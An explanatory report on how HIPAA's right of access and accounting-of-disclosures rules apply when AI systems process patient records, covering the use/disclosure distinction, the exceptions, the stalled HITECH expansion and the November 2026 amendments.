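# AI use of patient records and HIPAA's accounting-of-disclosures and access rights

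## What does HIPAA let patients find out about their records?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main United States law on the privacy of medical records. Congress passed it in 1996, largely to help workers keep their health insurance between jobs and to standardise electronic billing. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls privacy "to some extent a second-order policy priority" in the lawmaking of that era, behind wider health care reform. Congress left the privacy rules to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which issued them in December 2000. These rules, known together as the Privacy Rule, restrict what hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with patients' information and give patients some rights to see what those organisations hold and where they have sent it.

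HHS wrote HIPAA's access and accounting-of-disclosures rights with people in mind, such as a clerk opening a chart or one office posting a copy to another. AI systems now continually read, score and summarise the same charts, and some are trained on them. How much of this a patient can find out depends mostly on a few definitions, some of them more than twenty years old.

HHS is also changing the rules. It published amendments on 19 November 2026 that take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on the new rule by GAO, Congress's audit office. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). The older text still governs in December 2026, so the definitions below come from it.

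### Who must follow the rules, and for what information

HIPAA binds particular organisations, called covered entities: health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another) and health care providers that bill electronically. When HHS first issued the rules, it acknowledged that many others handle health information but said that "our jurisdiction under the statute is limited to" those three groups, in commentary reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's annotated edition. HIPAA covers a clinic that hires a billing service to send its claims, but not a therapist who takes only cash and never sends an electronic claim. Life insurers and the makers of fitness apps are generally outside HIPAA, even if they hold the same laboratory result as the patient's hospital, and information that passes to them from a regulated organisation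 usually loses HIPAA's protection.

The rules also apply to business associates, the contractors that handle patient information for a covered entity. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists jobs such as billing, quality assurance, practice management, and legal, accounting and consulting services. A covered entity must have a contract with each business associate that limits what the contractor may do with the information. An AI company that receives recordings of medical visits from a clinic and sends back draft notes clearly fits the definition. If the same company sells a chatbot directly to consumers, it is not acting as a business associate when a consumer types in a diagnosis.

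These organisations must safeguard protected health information, or PHI. The term builds on an older one, "individually identifiable health information", which is defined in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. The information must concern a person's "past, present, or future physical or mental health or condition", the care they receive, or payment for that care. It must also identify the person, or give a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify them. PHI can be on paper, spoken or stored in computer files.

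On its plain wording, the definition of PHI covers AI predictions about a patient's health because it includes information about "future" health. For example, if a hospital's software puts a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 12 percent, that number in the patient's file is PHI just as much as the blood test behind it, even though no clinician wrote it down. If a hospital removes patients' identities from its records by a method that HIPAA accepts, HIPAA no longer regulates the resulting de-identified data.

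### Use and disclosure

A patient's rights depend largely on whether an organisation uses PHI or discloses it. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, defines use as the "sharing, employment, application, utilization, examination, or analysis" of identifiable health information within the organisation that maintains it. The text that Bricker reproduces defines disclosure as any "release, transfer, provision of access to, or divulging" of information, by whatever means, to someone "outside the entity holding the information". Letting an outsider look at a screen is therefore a disclosure, even if nothing changes hands.

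The same software can involve either a use or a disclosure of a patient's chart, depending on who runs it, even though the score is the same and the patient would notice no difference. If a hospital runs a sepsis model on its own computers, the model examines and analyses the chart inside the hospital, which is a use. If the hospital buys the identical model as a service and the chart goes to the vendor's servers for scoring, the hospital has made a disclosure, because the vendor is a separate organisation. This holds even if the vendor works under contract and does only what the hospital asks. The definition of a business associate reflects this, since it covers services that involve "the disclosure of protected health information" to the contractor.

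The patient usually doesn't need to approve either arrangement, because covered entities may use and disclose PHI without permission for treatment, payment and health care operations.

eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* defines treatment as the "provision, coordination, or management of health care and related services". A family doctor who sends a patient's heart scan to a cardiologist is disclosing PHI for treatment. Payment includes getting care paid for and deciding what a plan will cover, as when a hospital sends an insurer the diagnosis and procedure codes for a broken wrist. Health care operations are the activities involved in running the organisation. A hospital whose staff review last year's surgical charts to learn why infections rose is using PHI for operations.

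Operations is by far the loosest of these categories. It includes accreditation, fraud detection, insurance underwriting, business planning, customer service and the creation of de-identified data. A quality study counts as operations only if "the obtaining of generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose"; otherwise it is research, which has separate rules. The definition also mentions "training programs", but these are for students and practitioners learning under supervision. Before November 2026, HHS had last amended this section in January 2013, and the text does not list software that learns. Anyone who wants to classify model development as operations has to argue from the general items on the list, such as quality improvement or business planning.

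According to Gayed, the November amendments add a provision that lets covered entities disclose PHI without asking the patient, to social services agencies, community organisations and home-based care providers, to coordinate that patient's care. An insurer's care manager could, for instance, talk to a housing agency about a diabetic member who keeps missing appointments.

### Four rights and one enforcer

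Patients cannot veto most routine handling of their records, so their rights to information matter a good deal. The Privacy Rule contains four such rights, all in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2018).

The first is the notice of privacy practices (section 164.520), which patients receive at a first visit. It describes the kinds of uses and disclosures the organisation may make, the patient's rights and the organisation's duties. Providers have had to make a good-faith effort to get patients to sign an acknowledgement of the notice. According to *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026), a bulletin from the community pharmacists' association (NCPA), pharmacies will no longer need to do this from 19 January 2027, but they must still have a notice and will have to add new text to it.

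The right of access (164.524) lets patients see and copy the PHI in a designated record set, roughly their medical and billing records and whatever else the organisation uses to make decisions about them. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the new rule cuts the time an organisation has to answer a request from 30 days to 15. The rule still allows one extension of up to 30 days, according to Gayed, but the organisation must explain the delay in writing within the first 15 days. Viewing or downloading electronic records through a patient portal or a personal health application will be free.

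Under the right of amendment (164.526), patients may ask an organisation to correct a record they believe is wrong or incomplete. The organisation may refuse if it considers the record accurate, and the patient may then add a statement of disagreement.

Finally, patients can request an accounting of disclosures (164.528), which lists certain disclosures the organisation made in the previous six years. It excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, and it has never covered internal uses, because they are not disclosures.

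These rights differ a lot in what a patient can learn from them. Every patient gets the same notice, so it can describe a practice without showing whether the practice involved a particular patient's record. Amendment helps only patients who already know what their records contain. Patients who want to learn something new about their own records are left with access, for finding out what an organisation holds, and accounting, for finding out where the information went.

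A patient whose request is refused, or who suspects a violation, can complain to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that writes and enforces the privacy rules. The complaint must be in writing and must normally be filed within 180 days of when the patient knew, or should have known, of the problem. OCR may investigate, negotiate a settlement with a plan of correction, or impose a civil penalty. Since 2019 it has announced more than fifty settlements and penalties in a right-of-access campaign against late, overpriced or missing records.

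Patients cannot sue under HIPAA because the statute contains no private right of action. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit declined to infer one in *Acara v. Banks* (2006), where a doctor had allegedly revealed a patient's information during a deposition, and other federal courts have taken the same view. State attorneys general have been able to bring HIPAA cases on behalf of residents since 2009. Some state courts also let patients sue under state law and cite HIPAA as the standard of reasonable care, as the Connecticut Supreme Court did in *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014). These routes are useful to patients who know what happened, but a system that relies on complaints works poorly for events patients have no way of noticing, such as an AI system reading their chart.

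### What AI systems do with records

The most visible use is probably the AI scribe. A phone or microphone in the examination room records the conversation, one model turns the speech into text, and another condenses the text into a visit note, which the clinician edits and signs. Other systems work out of sight. Risk models use vital signs and test results to score, at intervals, a patient's chance of, for example, deteriorating overnight or returning to hospital within a month. Insurers use software to compare claims and requests for advance approval with the plan's coverage rules and to separate the easy cases from those that need a human reviewer. When a patient messages a doctor through an online portal, a language model may read the message and parts of the chart, then draft a reply for a nurse or doctor to check.

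These uses of AI are common. The federal government's health technology office reported in September 2025 that 71 percent of US hospitals had used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. In an American Medical Association survey published in February 2025, 66 percent of physicians reported using AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 percent in 2023. The physicians' figure includes tasks that may not involve patient records, such as summarising medical research. Both figures are for 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since then, so use is probably higher now.

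All these examples are inference, which means running a finished model on a particular input, such as one patient's chart. Inference doesn't change the model. It produces an output (a note, a score, a draft reply) and often an inference log, which records the model's input and output. Training happens earlier, when developers run the model on a large set of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to correct its errors. They may later train the model further on newer or more specialised data, which is called fine-tuning.

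The two stages involve patients in different ways. Developers might build the sepsis model from the records of 200,000 past admissions, and most of those patients will never receive a score from it. Once the hospital switches it on, the model processes each new patient's chart, perhaps every hour, and the result may affect that patient's care the same night. Former patients have reason to ask whether their records were used to build the model, while current patients are more likely to ask whether it processed their charts, what it produced and who saw the result. If the vendor keeps its inference logs, a current patient's chart can also become training data later.

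Much of the everyday work described here counts as treatment, payment or operations, so it doesn't require the patient's permission, whether it happens inside the hospital as a use or through a vendor as a disclosure. Training is harder to classify, particularly when a vendor wants to improve a product it sells to others. In either case, the patient is unlikely to hear about it unless someone chooses to mention it or one of the four HIPAA rights compels an answer.

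## What must an accounting of disclosures list, and what does it leave out?

A short rule, 45 CFR 164.528, governs the accounting of disclosures. According to eCFR's *Security and Privacy*, current to July 2026, HHS last amended the rule in August 2002, when many doctors still kept their charts on paper. The November 2026 amendments probably don't change it. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), a set of slides on the proposal behind those amendments, covers topics including access, care coordination, emergencies and privacy notices, but not accounting.

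### What the patient receives

A patient who asks for an accounting gets a written list of disclosures from the six years before the request, or from a shorter period if the patient prefers. Each entry must give the date, the recipient's name (and address, if the organisation knows it), a brief description of the information, and a brief statement of purpose that is clear enough for the patient to understand the basis for the disclosure. If the recipient asked for the information in writing, the organisation may supply a copy of that request instead of the statement of purpose.

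An entry might record that on 14 March 2025 the hospital sent a patient's name, address and test result to the county health department, because state law requires doctors to report tuberculosis. The entry doesn't have to include the report itself or name the employee who sent it. If the health department passes the report to another agency, the hospital doesn't have to list that disclosure.

Organisations can shorten the list when they repeatedly send information to the same recipient for a single public purpose. For example, a hospital that updates a state cancer registry every month for four years can give full details for the first disclosure, state that the rest were monthly, and give the date of the last one.

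The list must also cover disclosures "to or by business associates". For example, if a company hired to copy a hospital's charts answers a subpoena on the hospital's behalf, the disclosure belongs on the hospital's list, and the hospital's contract must require the company to supply the details. Including disclosures to business associates adds less to the list, because hospitals mostly send them records for payment or operations, and the list omits disclosures for those purposes.

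The organisation has 60 days to answer a request for an accounting. It can take another 30 if, within the first 60, it explains the delay in writing and gives the date by which it will answer. The new limit for access requests is shorter, at 15 days before any extension. The first accounting in any 12-month period is free. For further requests in that period, the organisation may charge a reasonable fee based on its costs, but it must tell the patient the fee beforehand and let them withdraw or narrow the request.

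Law enforcement and health oversight agencies can have disclosures made to them temporarily left off the list. The agency must state that an accounting would be reasonably likely to impede its work and say how long the disclosures need to stay off. A spoken request lasts at most 30 days unless the agency follows up in writing. The rule sets no maximum for written requests.

Organisations must keep the details needed for all these entries, whether or not a patient ever asks. But HHS's official Q&A page, *Right to an Accounting of Disclosures*, confirms that the Privacy Rule doesn't require them to document what they use or disclose for treatment, payment or operations. So a hospital that leaves its insurer correspondence off the list may not have a fuller version, because this rule never required it to make one.

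### The exceptions and the reasons for them

The rule has nine exceptions, and the one for treatment, payment and health care operations excludes the most disclosures. HHS defended it in 2002, in commentary reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. It wrote that the accounting was a way for people to find out the "non-routine purposes" for which an organisation had disclosed their information, and who had it besides their own provider or health plan. Patients presumably know that their doctor writes to specialists and bills their insurer, so they would learn little from a list of those letters and bills.

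The argument for leaving disclosures out of the accounting is fairly convincing for treatment and payment, but much less so for operations, where the recipient may be a consultant, an accreditation body or a data analysis firm that the patient has never heard of. Patients can't necessarily guess that these disclosures happen, even though they are routine for the hospital. Congress passed a law in 2009 to end this exception for disclosures made through electronic health records, but HHS has never put the change into effect.

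Another large exception covers disclosures that the patient authorised on a signed form. The original rule of December 2000 required organisations to list these, but HHS dropped the requirement in 2002, reasoning that patients already knew about them. Most commenters agreed with the change, but some pointed out that an accounting also lets patients check whether an organisation kept to what they had signed. One cited press reports about a drugstore chain whose customers had signed a log to decline a talk with the pharmacist. The chain had allegedly attached those signatures to forms agreeing to marketing.

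HHS replied that such abuses, and the chance that an accounting would expose them, were "too remote to warrant the burden". Organisations had to keep the signed forms anyway, and HHS preferred proper oversight to "the happenstance of discovery by an individual". The stored form helps once somebody complains, but customers who don't know that a company has reused their signature have no reason to complain.

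HHS also exempted limited data sets, which are still PHI but lack names and other direct identifiers. It argued that the missing identifiers and the data use agreement protect patients, and that tracking these disclosures would be too burdensome. This reasoning, unlike that for authorised disclosures, doesn't assume that patients know about the disclosure. A hospital can send a limited data set covering every patient it treated last year, and the disclosure won't appear in any of their accountings.

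Incidental disclosures are exempt for a more practical reason. If a visitor overhears a nurse through a curtain, the hospital may never know.

The remaining exceptions are narrower:

- disclosures to the patient;
- entries in a hospital's directory, and information given to family or others involved in the patient's care, where the patient usually has a chance to object;
- disclosures for national security or intelligence;
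- disclosures to prisons, or to police who have the patient in custody;
- disclosures from before the organisation had to comply with the Privacy Rule, which for most was April 2003 and so no longer matters.

In 2002, many commenters asked HHS to also exempt from the accounting public health reports, disclosures required by law, all disclosures to government bodies, and disclosures to insurers investigating claims. HHS refused. It accepted that an accounting might sometimes discourage a worthwhile activity, but gave priority to "the individual's right to know who is using their information".

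An accounting must also list mistaken and unlawful disclosures. The main exception covers disclosures for treatment, payment and operations only if they follow the Privacy Rule's conditions, so it doesn't apply when a hospital emails a chart to the wrong company or sells records without permission. These disclosures will appear only if the hospital notices and records them.

### Studies of 50 or more people

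Research disclosures often fall under the exceptions already described. The accounting doesn't have to list a disclosure if the patient signed an authorisation to join the study or the researchers received only a limited data set. The research disclosures it must list mostly involve identifiable records for which an ethics or privacy board has waived the need for patients' permission. It must also list disclosures to researchers who look through charts to plan a study or who study the records of people who have died.

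For a study involving fewer than 50 people, the patient gets an ordinary entry. If the study involves 50 or more, the organisation may instead provide a list of studies that might have included the patient. For example, a hospital that gives a university the records of 3,000 people treated for chest infections can add the study to a single list instead of noting it in 3,000 places. It can then give that list to any patient whose record might have been included.

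For each study, the list must contain:

- its name, and a plain-language description of its purpose and of how the researchers selected records;
- the type of information disclosed;
- the date or period of the disclosures, including the last one;
- the name, address and telephone number of the sponsor and of the researcher who received the information;
- a statement that the patient's information "may or may not have been disclosed".

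If the patient asks, and their record was reasonably likely to have been included, the hospital must help them contact the sponsor and the researcher.

HHS had rejected this idea in December 2000 because it thought patients deserved the same detail about research as about other disclosures. It offered researchers the summary for repeated disclosures instead. According to the commentary in Bricker Graydon, researchers explained in 2002 that the summary didn't help because it covered many transfers to one recipient, while their difficulty was the number of records in each transfer. Some warned that hospitals might stop taking part in research. HHS changed its mind and said it would monitor whether the lists gave patients meaningful information. It also encouraged hospitals to group studies by disease and to tell patients about actual disclosures where they could, but didn't require either.

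The usefulness of such a list depends largely on the studies' selection criteria. Someone who has never had a chest infection can rule out the university's study at once. But an entry for a study of all adults admitted between 2019 and 2024 rules out very few patients, and a large teaching hospital may have hundreds of studies to list. The uncertainty matters more when researchers use the records to build AI models, since these projects tend to draw on very broad groups of patients.

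### A test in four questions

The whole rule reduces to four questions, which work best in this order:

1. **Is the information PHI?** If the organisation has properly de-identified it, the accounting leaves it out.
2. **Did it leave the organisation?** If only the organisation's own staff or software handled it, this was a use, and the accounting leaves it out. If an outsider could see it, this was a disclosure.
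3. **What was the purpose?** If it was treatment, payment or health care operations, the accounting leaves it out, whoever the recipient was.
4. **Does another exception apply?** The main ones to check are patient authorisation and limited data sets. If none applies and the disclosure happened within the past six years, it belongs on the list, either as an entry of its own, within a summary of repeated disclosures, or as a study that may have included the patient.

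Organisations have some say over where their boundaries lie under HIPAA. The eCFR's text lets legally separate covered entities under common ownership or control designate themselves as a single covered entity. If five hospitals in a chain do this, a chart that moves from one to another counts as staying inside the organisation. A university with a hospital can instead designate only the hospital as its health care component. HIPAA then restricts what the hospital may share with the rest of the university much as if the two were separate organisations.

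### One patient and five recipients

Suppose a woman goes to the hospital in March 2025 with a cough, and tests show she has tuberculosis. The hospital sends her chart to a lung specialist at another practice and her billing codes to her insurer. It also reports the case to the county health department, as state law requires. That autumn she sues her former employer, and the judge orders the hospital to produce her records. Early in 2026 the hospital gives a university identifiable records of 3,000 patients with chest infections, including hers, under a waiver from an ethics board. In December 2026 she asks the hospital for an accounting.

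| Recipient | Purpose | In the accounting? |
|---|---|---|
| Lung specialist | Treatment | No |
| Insurer | Payment | No |
| County health department | Report required by state law | Yes |
| Court | Court order | Yes |
| University | Research under a waiver | Yes, but perhaps only as a study that may have included her |

All five recipients are outside the hospital and received PHI, so the first two questions exclude none of them. The third excludes the specialist and the insurer, who probably hold more of her information than anyone else on the list and may well have passed some of it on. Her accounting will list two of the other three recipients and possibly the third.

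Small changes in the facts would shorten the list further. The university's entry would disappear if she had signed a form to join the study, or if the university had received a limited data set or de-identified data. The court's entry would disappear if she had sued the hospital instead of her employer, because the records the hospital disclosed to defend itself would count as health care operations. The health department's entry could also disappear if all it received was a limited data set under a data use agreement.

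Other patients would have different entries. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *HIPAA*, a guide for health care providers, gives as examples reports of immunisations, births, deaths, abuse and neglect, as well as information for organ donation. The guide also describes the accounting as a list of "who has seen their health information" for reasons unrelated to their care, which is too broad. If a hospital clerk opens a neighbour's chart out of curiosity, the accounting won't include it unless the clerk tells someone outside the hospital, because a look by the hospital's own staff is not a disclosure.

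### How often do patients ask?

Patients appear to request an accounting of disclosures rarely, though there seems to be no national count. In its *Request for Information on Modifying HIPAA Rules To Improve Coordinated Care* (2018), HHS asked covered entities how many accounting requests they received each year and how many staff hours it took to answer one, which suggests that it didn't have good figures. For its official paperwork estimates, HHS has assumed about 5,000 requests a year nationwide, at three minutes each. HHS (2021) estimated that organisations receive 2.46 million requests a year under the right of access, half of them from patients who want copies for themselves. That would be roughly one accounting request for every 500 access requests. Both numbers are assumptions, so the ratio could be well off, but only a very large error would close the gap.

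When HHS asked for information on accounting in 2010, most of the hospitals, practices and insurers that replied also reported few requests or none. They had a reason to stress low demand, since HHS was considering whether to make them track much more. Still, it would be odd for so many of them to overlook regular requests.

Answering requests is probably a small part of the total cost. HHS valued a medical records technician's time at $44.80 an hour in 2021, so three minutes costs a little over $2. That looks too low for a hospital that has to search several departments and ask its contractors, but even a few hours of work would cost only about a hundred dollars. Record-keeping costs more, because an organisation must log every disclosure that could appear on a list, even though the great majority of patients never ask for one. Commenters told HHS in 2002 that public health reports were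 especially hard to track, because doctors and nurses often sent them directly and the central records office never saw them.

When the Government Accountability Office reviewed the Privacy Rule's first year in 2004, it heard similar complaints from providers and health plans, who described the accounting duty as one of the most burdensome parts of the rule. It recommended that HHS exempt public health reports required by law and have patients told about them in the privacy notice instead. HHS never made that change. Reliable figures for what organisations spend on this tracking are hard to find.

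Patients who don't request an accounting may still care where their records go. They may have noticed, or their hospital may have told them, that the list leaves out most of the sharing they would want to know about. For example, if a patient suspects that an insurer passed her diagnosis to a data company as part of its business operations, the accounting won't show it. Many others have probably never heard of the right, which is described in a few lines of a notice that few people read.

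Comparing accounting requests with access requests also doesn't show how many patients would want a fuller accounting. People need copies of their records for practical reasons, such as changing doctors or applying for disability benefits, while an accounting mostly satisfies curiosity or suspicion. A fuller list might therefore attract more requests than the current one but still far fewer than access does. The low number of accounting requests is good evidence that few patients want the list HHS designed in 2000, but it is little evidence of how many would want one that included the specialist, the insurer and the insurer's contractors.

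## Why was the right never extended to routine disclosures?

In February 2009, Congress tried to close the largest gap in the accounting. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of that year's economic stimulus law, paid doctors and hospitals to adopt EHRs and strengthened HIPAA's privacy protections. Section 13405(c) required the accounting to include disclosures for treatment, payment and operations. More than seventeen years later, HHS still hasn't written this requirement into its rules.

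### What Congress ordered

Under Section 13405(c), as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), if a covered entity uses an EHR, the exception for treatment, payment and operations "shall not apply to disclosures through an electronic health record". The section lets patients ask for an accounting of these disclosures going back three years, half the period for other disclosures.

The change does not cover paper charts. It also excludes internal uses, because Congress kept the word "disclosures". In the tuberculosis example, the hospital would have had to list the lung specialist and the insurer if it sent them the woman's information through its EHR, but not the nurses and clerks who opened her chart.

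Congress gave organisations a choice about how to report disclosures by their business associates. A hospital could add its contractors' disclosures to its own list, or it could give the patient contact details for every contractor and leave her to ask each one. If the hospital had 200 contractors, the second option would require the patient to make 200 requests to get a complete list.

The statute left HHS to decide what each entry must contain. It required HHS to consider both patients' interest in "learning the circumstances under which their protected health information is being disclosed" and the administrative burden of tracking disclosures. It didn't specify how to weigh the two, so HHS could have defended either a detailed list or a sparse one.

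HHS had to issue its regulations within six months of adopting a technical standard for recording these disclosures in EHRs. Its health technology office adopted one on 13 January 2010 (Federal Register, 2011). The standard called for the date, time, patient, user and a description of each disclosure. The regulations were therefore due in July 2010, but that month the technology office made the recording feature optional, so vendors could sell certified EHR software without it.

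The new duty was supposed to start in 2011 for organisations that acquired an EHR after 1 January 2009, and in 2014 for those that already had one. HHS could postpone these dates to 2013 and 2016 at the latest. All these dates have passed, so on a literal reading the exception ended years ago and hospitals already owe patients the fuller list.

HHS has treated the duty as not taking effect until it issues regulations, and its guidance still tells organisations that they needn't document these disclosures. A hospital that wanted to follow the statute anyway would have to guess what to put in each entry. A patient who believed the hospital owed her the list could only complain to OCR, which was also supposed to write the regulations.

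### The access report

In May 2010, HHS asked for views on extending the right and received about 170 responses, most of them from organisations that would have to provide the accountings. More than 120 respondents warned of substantial burdens, and more than 80 expected little or no benefit to patients. About ten supported the extension, arguing that a fuller accounting would build trust and discourage bad behaviour.

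Practical details in the responses also shaped what HHS did next. Almost everyone who described their EHR system reported that it couldn't distinguish uses from disclosures. Some organisations also reported that patients had withdrawn their requests for an accounting after learning that it wouldn't show improper access by staff. These patients usually had a particular person or incident in mind.

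On 31 May 2011, HHS proposed splitting section 164.528 into two rights (76 Fed. Reg. 31426). One was a shorter version of the existing accounting. The other was new, an "access report" showing who had opened a patient's electronic records in the past three years. Each entry would give:

- the date and time;
- the name of the person who opened the record, or of their organisation if the person's name was unavailable;
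- what information they opened, if the system had recorded it;
- what they did, such as creating, changing or deleting something, again if the system had recorded it.

The woman with tuberculosis might have learned from her report that a particular nurse opened her test results at 9.12 one morning, that a billing clerk looked at her file a week later, and that somebody at the lung specialist's practice viewed her scan through a shared system. The report wouldn't have shown why, since most systems didn't record a purpose.

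Congress had asked for an accounting only of disclosures, and HHS gave two reasons for including uses as well. It believed patients wanted to know who had seen their records, whether or not that person worked for the hospital. It also thought listing everything might be easier than reprogramming systems to separate uses from disclosures.

For a similar reason, HHS would have the access report cover every electronic system that held part of a designated record set, not just the EHR. A large hospital runs many electronic systems, and there was no consensus on which of them made up its EHR. HHS also rejected giving patients a list of contractors, because patients might feel uncomfortable approaching companies they had never dealt with. Covered entities would instead have to collect the contractors' data themselves.

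| | Existing accounting | HITECH Act, 2009 | Proposed access report, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures for treatment, payment and operations | No | Yes, if made through an EHR | Yes, if made through an electronic designated record set |
| Internal uses | No | No | Yes |
| Period | Six years | Three years | Three years |
| Purpose of each entry | Yes | Left to HHS | No |
| Contractors | Included | Included, or a list of contractors to ask | Included |

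HHS expected the report to be fairly cheap to produce because it thought the data already existed. HIPAA's Security Rule, which protects electronic PHI, requires organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in their systems and to review the results regularly. HHS reasoned that any compliant system should already be logging each user's access, so a hospital would only have to turn the raw log into something a patient could read.

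This assumption was the weakest part of the proposal. The Security Rule doesn't explicitly require logs to show which patient's record each user opened. Even if the logs did show this, the hospital would have to pull them from every relevant system, obtain more from its contractors, match user IDs to names and merge the results into one document. HHS acknowledged most of these steps in the Federal Register but still described the process as largely automated.

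The report would also have missed some disclosures, because it would have recorded only people opening records in a system, not what they did with the information elsewhere. If a clerk opened a chart and later emailed a saved copy to an outside company, the patient would see the clerk's name but not the company's.

The report was also weak on access by software. When one of a hospital's systems drew data from another, the report could simply name the hospital as the reader. HHS encouraged organisations to describe the system but didn't propose to require it, citing the burden and suggesting that patients' interest in these exchanges "may be limited". That was a reasonable guess in 2011, when a typical exchange might have been a laboratory system passing a result to a chart. With a sepsis model that reads the chart every hour, the same approach could give the patient a long list of entries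 naming the hospital, with no sign that a model was involved.

HHS also proposed to cut the accounting itself from six years to three and limit it to information from designated record sets. The accounting would have kept the disclosures HHS thought most likely to affect people's legal or personal interests, such as those to courts, police and workers' compensation schemes. It would have dropped research disclosures, most disclosures required by law, and unlawful disclosures that the organisation had already reported to the patient in a breach notice. The woman with tuberculosis would have lost two of her three possible entries, those for the health department and the university.

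### Opposition and support

HHS took comments until 1 August 2011, and many covered entities strongly opposed the proposed revisions, according to Mondaq's *OCR's Proposed Revisions to Accounting for Disclosures Standard Produces Strong Opposition*. The accounting rule had attracted little attention until then. In Bloomberg Law's *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy* (2011), the lawyer Kirk Nahra called the rule "the newest lightning rod" in the debate about health privacy.

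The law firm Morgan Lewis (2011) raised a legal objection, that HHS was using its rulemaking to go beyond the HITECH Act and impose "entirely new obligations". HHS had openly relied on its broader authority under HIPAA, and it may well have had that authority. But the complaint had some force on policy grounds, because Congress had told HHS to consider the burden and HHS had proposed a much wider duty. Insurers had particular reason to object. Few of them kept anything like an EHR, so the statute barely affected them, but the access report would have covered their claims systems.

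Most of the other objections were practical. Hospitals and software vendors disputed that existing logs could produce the report. They also expected it to be very long, since dozens of people may open a patient's chart during a short hospital stay, many of them repeatedly. The American Hospital Association urged HHS to drop the access report.

Employers also worried about their staff's privacy and safety. Some organisations that replied in 2010 had already given this as a reason not to name the people who received information. A nurse on a psychiatric ward, for example, might not want a former patient to know her full name and shift times.

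Patient and privacy groups were more favourable to the access report. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which advises consumers, and the World Privacy Forum (2011), a nonprofit research group, sent HHS detailed comments. The strongest argument for the report was that it would help patients detect snooping. A patient who suspected that an ex-husband or a colleague had looked at her chart could check for the name without first persuading the hospital to investigate. Staff who knew that patients could check might also be less likely to snoop.

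The proposal also had drawbacks for privacy advocates, because it would have halved the period an accounting covers and left out some of the disclosures most useful to patients. An access report also couldn't replace a good accounting of disclosures to outsiders. A patient who wants to know whether her insurer gave her diagnosis to a data company needs the company's name and the reason for the disclosure. The access report would have had to include the name only in some cases, and never the reason.

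The critics were probably right about the logs, but their argument that patients wouldn't benefit was weaker because it relied mostly on low demand for the existing, much narrower list. To follow the statute closely, HHS would have had to make hospitals buy systems that could separate disclosures from uses. Ignoring the distinction avoided that cost but made the reports far longer and added staff names to them.

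### A smaller plan, then a withdrawal

In January 2013 HHS issued *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules*, which put most of the HITECH Act's privacy provisions into effect but left accounting of disclosures to a separate rule.

That September, the privacy working group of the Health IT Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts that advised HHS on electronic records, held a hearing on the issue. In December the committee recommended that HHS give up the access report as proposed and start with only disclosures outside the organisation. It also recommended that HHS test the technology in pilot projects before requiring anyone to use it, and that entries be allowed to name the organisation that received the information instead of an individual employee.

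The committee preferred investigations to lists as a way to address snooping. A patient who suspected improper access could ask the hospital to investigate and report back. To make this possible, the committee wanted HHS to amend the Security Rule to require logs to identify both the user and the patient whose record the user opened. HHS had assumed two years earlier that logs already did this.

The committee's plan was closer to what Congress had ordered and would have cost much less than the access report. But it would have given patients no list of internal uses, so they would have had no independent way to check a hospital's findings about its own staff. HHS didn't turn the recommendations into a rule.

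In its December 2018 request for information, HHS said it intended to withdraw the 2011 proposal, because many commenters had said the access report would burden organisations without giving patients much useful information. HHS accepted that it still had to carry out section 13405(c), and asked for new evidence on how to do so.

### The effect on addiction treatment records

The delay has also postponed a right for people treated for drug or alcohol problems. Federal law protects many of their treatment records more strictly than HIPAA does, partly so that people don't avoid seeking help for fear of the consequences. The U.S. Code, for example, bars anyone from using the records against the patient in civil or criminal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order.

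In 2020 Congress made it easier to share these records for ordinary care by letting patients sign a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. It also applied section 13405(c) to the resulting disclosures, so that patients who signed this broad consent could later find out where their records had gone.

HHS issued a rule making the changes in February 2024, and organisations had to comply with most of it by 16 February 2026, according to HIPAA Journal. The rule gives patients an accounting of the disclosures made with their consent in the previous three years, including those made through an EHR for treatment, payment and operations. But HHS has suspended this requirement until it revises HIPAA's own accounting rule to cover EHR disclosures. A patient who signed a general consent at an opioid clinic in March 2026 therefore has a formal right to the accounting, but HHS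 has set no date from which the clinic must provide it.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that HHS published on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848) goes back to the same 2018 request, which asked about four subjects: sharing information to coordinate care, involving families in care (particularly during the opioid crisis), privacy notices, and accounting. HHS developed many of the proposals in its *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* from the replies, according to its *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on 21 January 2021, covered the first three subjects but not accounting.

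The proposal then waited five years. In *Tribal Consultation on Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, HHS announced a consultation with tribal governments for 6 February 2026. It sent the final version to the White House budget office on 4 April, according to *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Organisations must comply by July 2027, though Pennic reports that they will have longer to update some existing contracts with business associates.

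The final rule almost certainly does not change section 164.528. Neither Gayed nor Pennic lists accounting among the rule's main changes. A revision covering EHR disclosures would also have ended the suspension for addiction treatment records, and lawyers who advise clinics would be very unlikely to miss that.

The rule adds the first definition of "electronic health record" to HHS's HIPAA regulations, which could still matter for accounting. The HITECH Act defined an EHR as an electronic record of health-related information that "authorized health care clinicians and staff" create, gather, manage and consult. According to Pennic, the new definition clarifies that these clinicians include those who treat the patient only indirectly, such as a radiologist who reads a scan for another doctor. It also covers imaging, laboratory and billing data.

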